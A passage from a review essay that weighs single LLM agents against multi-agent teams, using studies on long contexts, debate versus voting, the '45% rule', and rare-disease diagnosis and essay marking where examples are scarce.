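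The single agent got worse as its context grew. It mishandled 2.7% of transactions when the context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. With 20 transactions, the single agent reached the correct final balance on 49% of ledgers and the team on 64%. With 50, the figures were 4% and 18%, and with 100 they were 0% and 10%. The team generated about twice as much text as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in its notes, but the same amount on the longest. On the longest ledgers, the single agent took in 2 million tokens of input because it reread its whole context at every step, while the team took in 200,000.

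This is good evidence that a single agent can do worse than a team when its context gets long, but weaker evidence for specialists, because the agents in the ledger team had no separate roles or expertise, only fresh contexts. A single agent could get much the same benefit by periodically summarising its history and discarding the original, which Anchan and Sen describe as "decomposition without a second agent". It would still lose any information the summary left out.

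Length also affects some abilities more than others. In a preliminary test on the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and an arithmetic problem. The share of wrong results rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%. But the instructions also asked for a final line in a particular format, and the share of responses without it rose from zero to 25.5%. Repeating the instruction next to the question would probably prevent most of these omissions without a second agent.

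Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), whose work Anchan and Sen discuss, found a larger gain for a team on a task that required working through investors' transactions scattered in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with self-consistency and 96.5% with a team that experts had designed for the task, which cost about 16% more. Anchan and Sen attribute the gain to the fresh context for each investor. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists the same result among those where the team had tools that the single agent lacked. Both explanations may be right, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested six teams designed by software, which did worse than self-consistency on almost everything.

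### Is it the discussion or the extra answers?

Taking the most common of several answers often helps, even if the copies of the model never communicate. So when a five-agent debate beats a single answer from one model, the discussion may not have contributed to the improvement.

Wang, Jain and colleagues raised the general problem in *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024). According to Tran and Kiela's summary, many elaborate prompting and search methods no longer beat simpler ones when both had the same budget. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) examined multi-agent debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 28 of its results and found that, on average, the multi-agent systems were exactly as accurate as a single model that answered once, and about two points less accurate than one that answered several times.

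*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of debate from that of voting. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers recorded the majority answer. The copies then debated for two, three or five rounds before voting again. Any difference between the first and second votes must come from the debate. Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Longer debates usually lowered the average.

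The averages overstate voting's advantage on some of the tests. With Qwen, voting's whole lead comes from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate method with the best average scored 76%. The two were level on the other six sets. With Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. On the professional medicine set, the better method depended on the model. Qwen scored 79.4% with a vote and up to 81.6% with debate, a difference of six questions out of 272. Llama scored 82.0% with a vote and at most 80.2% with debate, and it fell to 58.5% when a central agent rewrote the answers for five rounds.

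Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. They model each agent as giving a weight to every possible answer, then adding the answers it reads in each round to those weights. If every agent gives the correct answer a weight of 60%, then on average 60% of the answers an agent reads will be correct. A particular debate may raise or lower the agent's weight on the correct answer, but the expected weight stays at 60%. Such a process is called a martingale. Voting can improve the odds. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time.

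The theory's weak point is that its agents count answers without judging the reasons, so a bad argument persuades them as easily as a good one. Debate should help if correct answers tend to come with better arguments and the model can tell which arguments are better. Choi and colleagues themselves improved debate by giving correct answers more influence on the other agents. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses their theory alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues (a different group from the Hu and colleagues who studied personas) that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The mathematics therefore doesn't rule debate out, and whether it helps depends on how real models respond to one another's arguments.

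Some debate systems do score higher than voting. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which mixes different models, scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while a simple majority vote of its agents scored 52.53%. The gap appears to be three questions out of 198, which is too few to show that debate works better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same pattern across nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents had beaten a single model that answered once. When the single model could answer several times and combine the results, the team's lead disappeared in 53 of them. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be noise. The team still led in the other 70, though often with no check that it had used the same amount of computing as the single model. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of teams, so the proportions may not hold for the literature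 as a whole.

His own experiment supports the same conclusion. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, a debate among copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 independent answers used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, a difference within the margin of error. But the debaters were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered independently. A doctor who treated agreement among the agents as a sign of reliability would be misled much more often by the debate.

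Voting can't correct a factual error that the model repeats in every sample. It also needs answers that software can count, such as a choice from A to D, and two sensible treatment plans will rarely match word for word. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing a team with a slightly more complex method, which uses one further model call to write a final version from several independent drafts. By his definition, this method is already a very small multi-agent system.

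### Several roles in one model pass

If the benefit of a role-playing team comes from its mixture of perspectives, we might be able to get that mixture without messages between agents. *One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a method called Mixture of Roles, which works on the model's activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model as it computes.

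The method starts from prompts for seven roles, including mathematician, sceptic and doctor. For each role, the researchers ran questions with and without the prompt and took the average difference in activations. This difference is a steering vector, and adding it to the activations pushes the model towards that role. Training then leaves the model itself unchanged but adjusts the vectors and a small router, which picks a few vectors for each question and sets how much of each to use. The system adds the blend once, halfway through the model's layers at the end of the question, and the model writes its answer in a single pass.

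Zeng and colleagues compared the single agent with four kinds of team on five sets of questions, using two small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the single agent averaged 69.3%, the same as the best team and 3.4 points above the plain model. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged 71.5%, against 72.4% for the best team and 69.7% for the plain model. It used about a twentieth as many tokens as the teams.

On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, neither Mixture of Roles nor the best team clearly beat a plain text prompt telling the model to act as a doctor. With Llama, the doctor prompt scored 64.8%, the best team 62.2% and Mixture of Roles 61.8%. With Qwen, the best team scored 62.0%, and the doctor prompt and Mixture of Roles both scored 60.8%. Each test appears to have had about 500 questions, which gives a margin of error of around four points, so none of these gaps means much. But the results give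 no reason to use a team of personas on questions like these.

Supporters of a single agent can take this as evidence that discussion between personas is unnecessary, at least for small models answering exam questions. The test is incomplete because Zeng and colleagues did not include self-consistency, and voting over a few extra samples might have done as well without any training. The results also give some support to using roles. Blending roles to suit the question improved on the plain model, and on MedQA the router mostly drew on vectors that had started as the teacher, the sceptic and the doctor.

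The method also has two practical drawbacks for a specialised field. It needs access to the model's activations, which the developers of closed models do not give their customers. The router also has to learn from questions with known answers, and a field with little data has few of these. A hospital with twenty worked cases could quickly write a doctor prompt, but it could not reliably train a router on so few examples.

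A blend of roles also cannot replace the search tool or the separate check in the porphyria example. A single agent could do the search if it had the tool. To check its work, it would have to either review it in the same context or start again in a fresh one, and starting again is close to using a separate verifier.

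## The view that the task decides

Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, argue that whether a team or a single agent does better depends on the task. In their experiments, a team with an orchestrator scored nearly twice as high as a single agent on financial research but half as high on crafting items in Minecraft. They attribute the difference to decomposability, or how far a task splits into parts that agents can do without waiting for one another's results.

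### Five architectures and six benchmarks

The study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier version, which Kim and colleagues summarised in January 2026, had 180 configurations and lacked the two programming benchmarks.

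The single agent could take up to ten steps. Each team had three working agents, organised in one of four ways:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns work over up to five rounds, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate for three rounds and settle on a shared answer.
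- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

On each benchmark, every architecture had the same tools and task prompts, so no team had a database or search tool that the single agent lacked. The study therefore tests ways of organising agents and provides little evidence about the specialised tools that made the porphyria team useful.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models. The values marked "about" come from relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

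| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a junior analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
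| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Kim and colleagues usually report these differences as percentages of the single agent's score. Their headline figures, a gain of 80.8% on finance and a loss of 70.0% on crafting, are changes of 28 and 40 percentage points. Teams gained much only on finance, so the evidence that some tasks suit teams comes mainly from one set of fifty questions. The independent team came last on five of the six benchmarks, though letting its agents vote on the answer would have been a fairer test of working in parallel.

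Kim and colleagues also matched computation only loosely. They matched the maximum number of steps and report an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for every system, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the independent team 11.4, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. They call the extra turns coordination overhead, and it was 285% for the centralised team. Across all six benchmarks, the centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent (46.3% against 46.6%), but had less than a third as many successes per token. It must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, and some of its gain on finance may come from the extra computation.

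Larger teams use even more turns and tokens. From a curve fitted to turn counts, Kim and colleagues project about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on web-development tasks. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use rose with every increase in team size. Developers pay for the total, so the per-agent minimum is not a reason to choose a team of eight.

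### Why financial research divides and crafting does not

Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with records of the agents' actions. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to craft a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the same task among three agents, giving one the recipe, another the inventory and the third the crafting. Only the third agent had anything useful to do, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

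In the finance example, which concerns a merger, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then one source at a time for another five turns, but still did not cover the merger broadly enough. The centralised team divided the work among three agents, none of which needed the others' results before starting. One took regulation and news, another took the filings, and the third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

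The steps in the crafting example depend on one another and the task is very short, but tasks with dependent steps can also be long. Anchan and Sen found that a relay of agents beat a single agent at keeping long running balances, although each step depended on earlier ones. They also measured how fast the single agent's accuracy fell with length and how much each hand-off reduced accuracy, and used both to calculate how long a task must be before the relay should do better. A sequential task may therefore suit a team if it is long and a short note can carry everything the next agent needs.

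Decomposability is also hard to judge in advance. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, but finance scored 0.407 and crafting 0.419, although teams did far better than single agents on one and far worse on the other. The score is also partly based on how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so using it to predict their performance is circular. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that complexity alone does not predict the result and point instead to whether the steps depend on one another, but their statistical model has no term for that. Their explanation fits the records well, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. A stronger test would have people classify new tasks before any team attempted them.

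### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that a developer could apply to a new task. They fitted a regression, an equation that estimates each configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of agents, the number of tools, the single agent's score on the benchmark and several measures of coordination. It also has interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. One of these terms gives the best-known result, reflected in the title of the peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

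The calculation uses two coefficients. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, then the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

with the number of agents on a logarithmic scale. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%. Below that, the equation predicts that more agents will help, and above it that they will hurt. The reasoning behind the rule is that a strong single agent leaves few failures to fix, while coordination costs as much as before.

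*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, derives a similar pattern for hierarchies of agents. Combining more reports moves a hierarchy towards a performance ceiling, which depends on how well messages preserve information and how often the agents make the same mistakes. A team near the ceiling gains little from extra members and would need better messages or more independent errors to improve further.

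The 45% figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The other coefficient, −0.236, is statistically significant only in the simplest analysis. Scores from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks carry less information than 260 unrelated results. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. A separate correction for testing 19 coefficients at once raised the original p-value to 0.084.

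Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe saturation as their most robust finding, because the coefficient on the single agent's score passed both checks. But that coefficient shows only that systems in general score higher where the single agent scores higher. The claim that teams stop helping strong agents depends on a different coefficient, −0.236, which passed neither check.

The single agent's score is not enough to predict whether a team will help. The single agent scored almost the same on finance (34.9%) and on Terminal-Bench (34.4%), both below the threshold, but the centralised team gained 28 points on finance and lost nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench. How well each task decomposes is a plausible explanation for the difference.

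The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the coordination measures and interactions together added very little. The left-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, whereas a hospital would need a prediction for a kind of task not included in the fitting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the equation predicts scores poorly for such tasks.

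They also conclude that coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools. This is plausible, since a team divides its budget among agents that may each need to work with the same tools. The supporting term multiplies the number of tools by efficiency, which is the success rate adjusted for the number of turns. Its coefficient is negative (−0.096), so taken literally, as tools increase it lowers predicted performance most for the most efficient system, the single agent. The term is also no longer statistically significant after the adjustment for shared benchmarks. On Workbench, which has by far the most tools (16), the teams ranged from 11% below the single agent to 6% above it.

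The strongest support for the 45% rule comes from a check on the two programming benchmarks. Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the highest-scoring of the four teams in 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the rule was right in 15. But each score came from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. The single agent scored below 45% in nine combinations, and in three of those the best team won by a single task. Picking the best of four noisy scores also favours teams. If the single agent is compared with the teams' average instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16.

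Chance alone would produce some of this agreement, as Yang and Shi (2026) explain in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Suppose an agent whose true accuracy is 45% scores 30% on an unlucky run, and a team that is no better scores 45% on the same tasks. The team appears to gain 15 points only because the single agent's score was unluckily low. Low single-agent scores will therefore tend to go with apparent gains for teams even if there is no real connection between the two.

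Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with the web-browsing benchmark. For each model, the equation incorrectly predicted that the hybrid team would be the best architecture. The scores did fit the broader idea, though. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while the two Gemini models rose from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%.

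### What 17-fold error amplification means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

The study uses the name "error amplification" for two measures. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The independent team failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

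Trace-level error amplification is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Relative to a single agent at 1, it is 4.4 for the centralised team, 5.1 for the hybrid team, 7.8 for the decentralised team and 17.2 for the independent team. Suppose an agent takes a revenue figure from the wrong year, two others build forecasts on it, and the orchestrator then notices and has all three start again. The wasted work can add a lot to the trace-level measure, but the final answer may still be right, in which case the mistake adds nothing to the task-level measure.

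The value of 17.2 comes from the team whose agents never communicate, so it is not evidence that mistakes spread through conversation. Kim and colleagues attribute it to separate mistakes that reach the combined output unchecked. Trace-level amplification also does little to predict scores. Neither the measure alone (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was significant. Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correction for the number of tests. Each architecture also has one fixed value across all six benchmarks, so the regression can't easily separate error amplification from other differences between the architectures.

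Single agents left out something established earlier in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the centralised team, probably because its orchestrator read every agent's findings. In 12.4% of cases, the hybrid team's agents misread messages, clashed over who should do what or worked from different versions of the facts. Teams with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% on finance tasks. A revenue figure is easy to check against a filing, but clinical pipelines often have no source as definite.

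### Later tests

Yang and Shi ran the most direct test of the 45% rule, using simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the tool calls and a policy advisor that answered questions about company rules. All three ran on the same model as the single agent. The team could write roughly four times as many tokens as the single agent normally used.

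The single agent scored clearly above 45% in ten of the combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and the team did worse in all ten, as the rule predicts. The single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two. The rule predicts that the team will do better in those cases, but it did worse by 13 and 22 points. Always choosing the single agent would therefore have been right in all twelve. In one more combination, where the single agent scored close to 45%, the two systems tied, though the team gained 10 points when a different model played the customer.

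The token limit was only part of the problem. Without it, the team in the 22-point case drew level with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other team still lost by 10 points. More seriously, the orchestrator never saw descriptions of the tools it asked the database agent to use. The database agent exactly followed only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change records. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change. They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each action in one context, with the descriptions in view. It beat the team by 24 and 8 points in the two low-scoring combinations. Planning and review therefore did not cause the team's low scores, but the division of work or the missing descriptions could have.

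Yang and Shi's explanation supports the emphasis on decomposability. They say that a customer reveals the problem a little at a time, so nobody can divide the work at the start. Yang and Shi could not tell whether the teams' disadvantage grows as the single agent improves, because the results varied too much between companies and models.

Two studies of programming agents also found that they did worse in teams. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that general-purpose teams consistently scored below a single agent on Terminal Bench 2.1 and NL2Repo Bench, and suggests that splitting the work broke up chains of dependent steps. This was true even with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than any in the original study. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.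 She attributes this to poor social skills, which would be a problem with the models and might improve with training. Better teamwork would help less if the cause is the dependencies in the task.

### What the rule predicts for a field with little data

Kim and colleagues did not test any medical tasks, and they list medical triage among the settings that future work should cover. Their models are also a generation or more behind those of late 2026. Applying their findings to a specialised field therefore means reasoning from the mechanism, and the two parts of their account can support opposite choices. A single agent may well score below 45% on rare diseases, and the threshold would then favour a team. But diagnosis is often sequential, in which case the decomposability argument would favour a single agent.

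A team of agents helps with only some causes of a low score. Several agents searching in parallel should help, as they did on the merger, when a single agent runs out of steps before it has searched all the relevant sources. More copies of an agent will not help if it lacks knowledge of a rare disease. The threshold can't be used to tell these two causes apart.

Many specialised tasks contain both kinds of work. In the porphyria example, agents could look up the safety of several antiepileptic drugs at the same time, but someone then had to weigh the ratings, the case reports and the patient's condition in a single decision. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tested one such task, working out which party to a cross-border sale owes value-added tax. Agents can classify the goods and look up the parties separately, but the final decision depends on all the results.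 With tokens matched, the team scored 0.065 higher than the undivided system, but the confidence interval included zero. By the study's preset criterion, the larger prompt budget could explain any advantage for the team.

The threshold is also hard to use where test cases are scarce. If a single agent scores 40% on thirty cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 58%, which is too wide a range to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. A specialist needs only a handful of cases, and no labelled answers, to judge which steps of the task depend on others.

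## Can specialised agents make up for missing examples?

Dividing a task among agents creates no new information about the field. A specialised agent helps with scarce data only if it brings in information from another source, such as a database, a written guideline, an expert or a different model. Which source would help depends on what the field lacks.

Retrieval is most useful when relevant text exists but the model never learned it. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that about 260 to 280 rare diseases are newly described each year. A model can't know about a disease first described after its training ended, but an agent with a search tool can find the paper. If nobody has described the disease, extra copies of a model will guess from the same knowledge as the first. A different model is a partial exception, because it may have learned something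 the first one didn't. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) attributes the gains of diagnostic teams mainly to mixing models from different companies rather than adding copies of the same one.

Retrieval helps less when a field lacks demonstrations. A guideline may recommend investigating any sudden, severe headache, while a demonstration shows what a specialist decided about a patient whose headache came on "fairly quickly" over an afternoon. A retrieval agent can supply such judgements only if someone has stored solved cases for it to search. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, a diagnostic agent with such a case bank, and attributes the agent's gains on rare diseases to the validated cases it retrieves. A field without a case bank may still have experts who can write down how they decide,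 and a written procedure can replace some demonstrations.

Specialised agents cannot replace labelled cases for testing. An agent can label more cases, but some of its labels will be wrong, so testing a system against them partly measures whether two models agree rather than whether the system is correct.

### Twelve annotated cases

Suppose a clinic has twelve past cases of a rare muscle disease, each with a referral letter and the treatment plan its specialists agreed on. A single agent can have all twelve complete cases in its prompt. It may pick up whatever pattern connects the letters to the plans, even one the specialists never put into words.

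A team of four agents can't use the cases so directly. The retrieval agent needs examples of good queries, the research agent examples of findings, the verifier examples of claims to accept or reject, and the synthesis agent examples of plans that follow from checked findings. Twelve examples for each agent come to 48 annotations. Of these, the clinic has only the twelve final plans, so an expert would have to write the other 36 queries, findings and verdicts.

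The developer could avoid some of this work by showing the examples only to the synthesis agent and giving the others written instructions. Or the developer could have a model work through the twelve cases and keep the intermediate steps from runs that ended in the right plan. But a run can reach the right plan through bad steps, and those steps would then become examples for the team.

Twelve cases are also too few for a test. If a system is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its score on twelve cases is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 12) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points, and the margin of error is about twice that. The clinic could test on all twelve by holding back one case at a time and putting the other eleven in the prompt, but the standard error would still be about 13 points.

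Trying several team designs makes the problem worse. If four designs are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the four will score about 83% on average. A developer who picks the winner will seem to have gained 13 points from a better design, even though all four are equally good.

### Marking reflections and essays

Two studies of marking student work come closest to testing whether a team of agents can replace examples. Each compared a team with a single agent, with and without examples.

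*Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent LLM Strategies for Automated Student Reflection Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using GPT-4o to score, from 0 to 3, what Kyushu University students wrote after each week's lecture. Three people scored about 1,500 reflections from one term, and their scores served as the correct answers. The single agent received a description of each score. The multi-agent system followed a decision tree, with a separate agent for the yes-or-no question at each branch. In the version with examples, the single agent saw one reflection for each of the four scores. Each agent in the multi-agent system saw example reflections with the right decision at its own branch, so the researchers had to annotate the intermediate decisions.

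Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 mark 450 essays by American secondary-school students on a scale from 1 to 6. In the multi-agent team, three agents judged content, structure and language, and a "chairman" agent set the final mark. The version with examples used twelve marked essays, two for each mark. Idowu and Almasoud measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

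| Study and measure | Examples | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, exact matches | None | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Li and colleagues, exact matches | 4 scored reflections (single agent); branch decisions (team) | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| Idowu and Almasoud, kappa | None | 0.566 | 0.592 |
| Idowu and Almasoud, kappa | 12 marked essays | 0.717 | 0.745 |

In both studies, a single agent with examples did much better than a team without them. For reflections, dividing the work among agents gained 0.8 points, while giving the single agent four examples gained 7.9. For essays, dividing the work gained 0.025, while giving the single agent twelve examples gained 0.150.

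The studies disagree about which design is better once examples are available. Li and colleagues suggest that a single agent can apply the examples to its overall judgement, whereas a team has trouble combining what its agents learn from them. This is plausible, but the single agent's rubric used general descriptions and the team's used the decision tree, so the difference in rubrics could explain the gap.

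A written rule required the essay team's chairman to give an essay 1 if any specialist did, and no more than 3 if any specialist gave it 2. With examples, the team correctly marked 22 of the 30 weakest essays and the single agent 14. Idowu and Almasoud attribute the difference to this rule. On essays that deserved a 4, where a strength can offset a weakness, the single agent was right on 63 of 103 and the team on 59. A developer could give a single agent the same rule and have it mark content, structure and language before giving a final mark, but the study did not test this.

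The team also made four model calls per essay, while the single agent made one. Overall, the team had 14 more exact matches out of 450 essays, which is within the margin of error, and a vote over four single-agent marks might have done as well.

Both studies compared no examples with one fixed set. No published experiment appears to have compared a team with a single agent at several numbers of examples. Idowu and Almasoud also leave this to future work.

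### Guidelines for seven red flags

Many fields have guidelines in writing even where they lack worked cases. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents uses guidelines better than a single model. Secondary headaches result from another condition, such as meningitis or a bleed in the brain, and some need urgent treatment.

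The researchers reviewed ten clinical guidelines and settled on seven red flags, including a sudden "thunderclap" onset, signs of meningitis and papilledema (swelling of the optic nerve where it enters the eye). Two headache specialists selected 90 published cases and agreed on which red flags each patient had. Some flags were rare, with only four patients having focal neurological deficits, such as weakness on one side of the body.

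In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator reads the case and calls whichever of seven specialist agents seem relevant. Each specialist looks for one red flag and answers yes or no with its evidence. Small models sometimes fail to make the calls they have planned, so ordinary code runs any planned specialist that the orchestrator didn't call. The single model looks for all seven flags at once.

Each design ran with a plain prompt and a guideline prompt. The plain prompt asked a direct question, such as whether the patient had papilledema. The guideline prompt added a definition, a list of signs and a rule for when to answer yes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported flags that are correct) with recall (the share of true flags that the system finds) and have a maximum of 1.

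| Model | Single, plain | Single, guideline | Team, plain | Team, guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

With Qwen-30b and guideline prompts, using a team instead of a single model raised F1 from 0.495 to 0.605. This overstates the team's advantage, because the guideline prompt made the single model worse, as it did for all five models. The team's F1 was still higher than the 0.542 the single model reached with a plain prompt. With Llama, the single model with a plain prompt beat the team with guideline prompts, although the paper's abstract reports that this team setup had the highest F1 across models.

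Averaged over the five models, adding guidelines and dividing the work together raised the score from 0.534 for the plain single model to 0.578. Adding guidelines alone lowered it to 0.508, and dividing the work alone lowered it to 0.469. The worst result for division came from Qwen-8b with plain prompts, where F1 fell from 0.557 to 0.376.

A likely explanation is that a small model can handle one set of criteria in a prompt but not seven. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar. If that is right, the benefit comes from short prompts, and a loop that gives one model each set of criteria in a fresh context might do just as well without an orchestrator. The study did not try such a loop, which would be a single-agent method by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test because no call uses another's output. The largest model tested had about 30 billion parameters, and a stronger one might handle all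 seven sets in one prompt.

The criteria can also introduce mistakes. The guideline prompt for thunderclap headache lists "first or worst headache of patient's life" as a sign, but a severe first headache is a separate red flag with its own agent, so both agents will probably flag some of the same patients.

For screening, the choice of measure also matters. With Qwen-30b, the plain single model found slightly more of the true red flags than the best team (recall of 0.806 against 0.796) but also raised more false ones. Because the test cases were all secondary headaches, the study can't show how often either design would flag an ordinary migraine. Wu and colleagues consider an F1 of 0.605 too low for clinical use. They report no confidence intervals, and with 90 cases, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

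### One agent with a written procedure

Unlike a guideline, a procedure sets out what to do next as well as what to look for. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, built a procedure for a single agent, which they call liteOdyssey. The agent forms a first impression from the patient's most specific symptoms, looks up candidate genes and gathers evidence for and against each disease. If its confidence is low, it searches again. Before it answers, it compares its leading candidate with rarer diseases that might fit the symptoms better.

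The procedure began as a description of how an expert works. GPT-5.4 followed it on 50 solved cases, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for the step where each failure began and proposed a correction. A clinician accepted a correction only if it was medically sound and did not lower performance on the 50 cases. The process ran for 42 rounds, 17 of which led to changes. The second model helped write the procedure, but the finished system has one agent.

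Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.4 throughout. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the system ranked the correct disease first. LIRICAL and the PhenoPacket Store are public collections of rare-disease cases. The middle column covers cases whose disease the researchers could not link to Orphanet, a directory of rare diseases. Many of these diseases are probably new or poorly indexed.

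| Version | LIRICAL (370 cases) | PhenoPacket, not linked (150) | PhenoPacket, broad sample (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Optimised prompt | 36.8 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| With public medical sources | 44.9 | 30.7 | 48.7 |
| With the full procedure | 55.9 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

Better wording did almost nothing where the model lacked knowledge. The medical sources supplied much of that knowledge, and the procedure seems to have helped the model judge how to use it. The last step also added specialised tools, so it doesn't test the procedure alone.

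The written rules also helped with diseases outside the 50 that shaped them. On these 679 diseases, the system was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the model alone. Fifty demonstrations might have taught the model only about the diseases they covered.

The gains were much smaller for patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whom ordinary investigation has failed to diagnose. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the procedure on 50 of these patients and tested it on the other 465. The full system ranked the correct disease first for 19.1% of those 465, compared with 15.5% for the same model without the procedure or tools. In a sample of 120 cases, physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer also scored the full system higher.

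The method needs clinicians as well as the 50 labels. They wrote the first draft and judged the changes, which added knowledge that the labels did not contain. A field with twelve cases and a willing expert could try the same method, but nobody has shown that it works with so few cases.

### Rare-disease teams and their case banks

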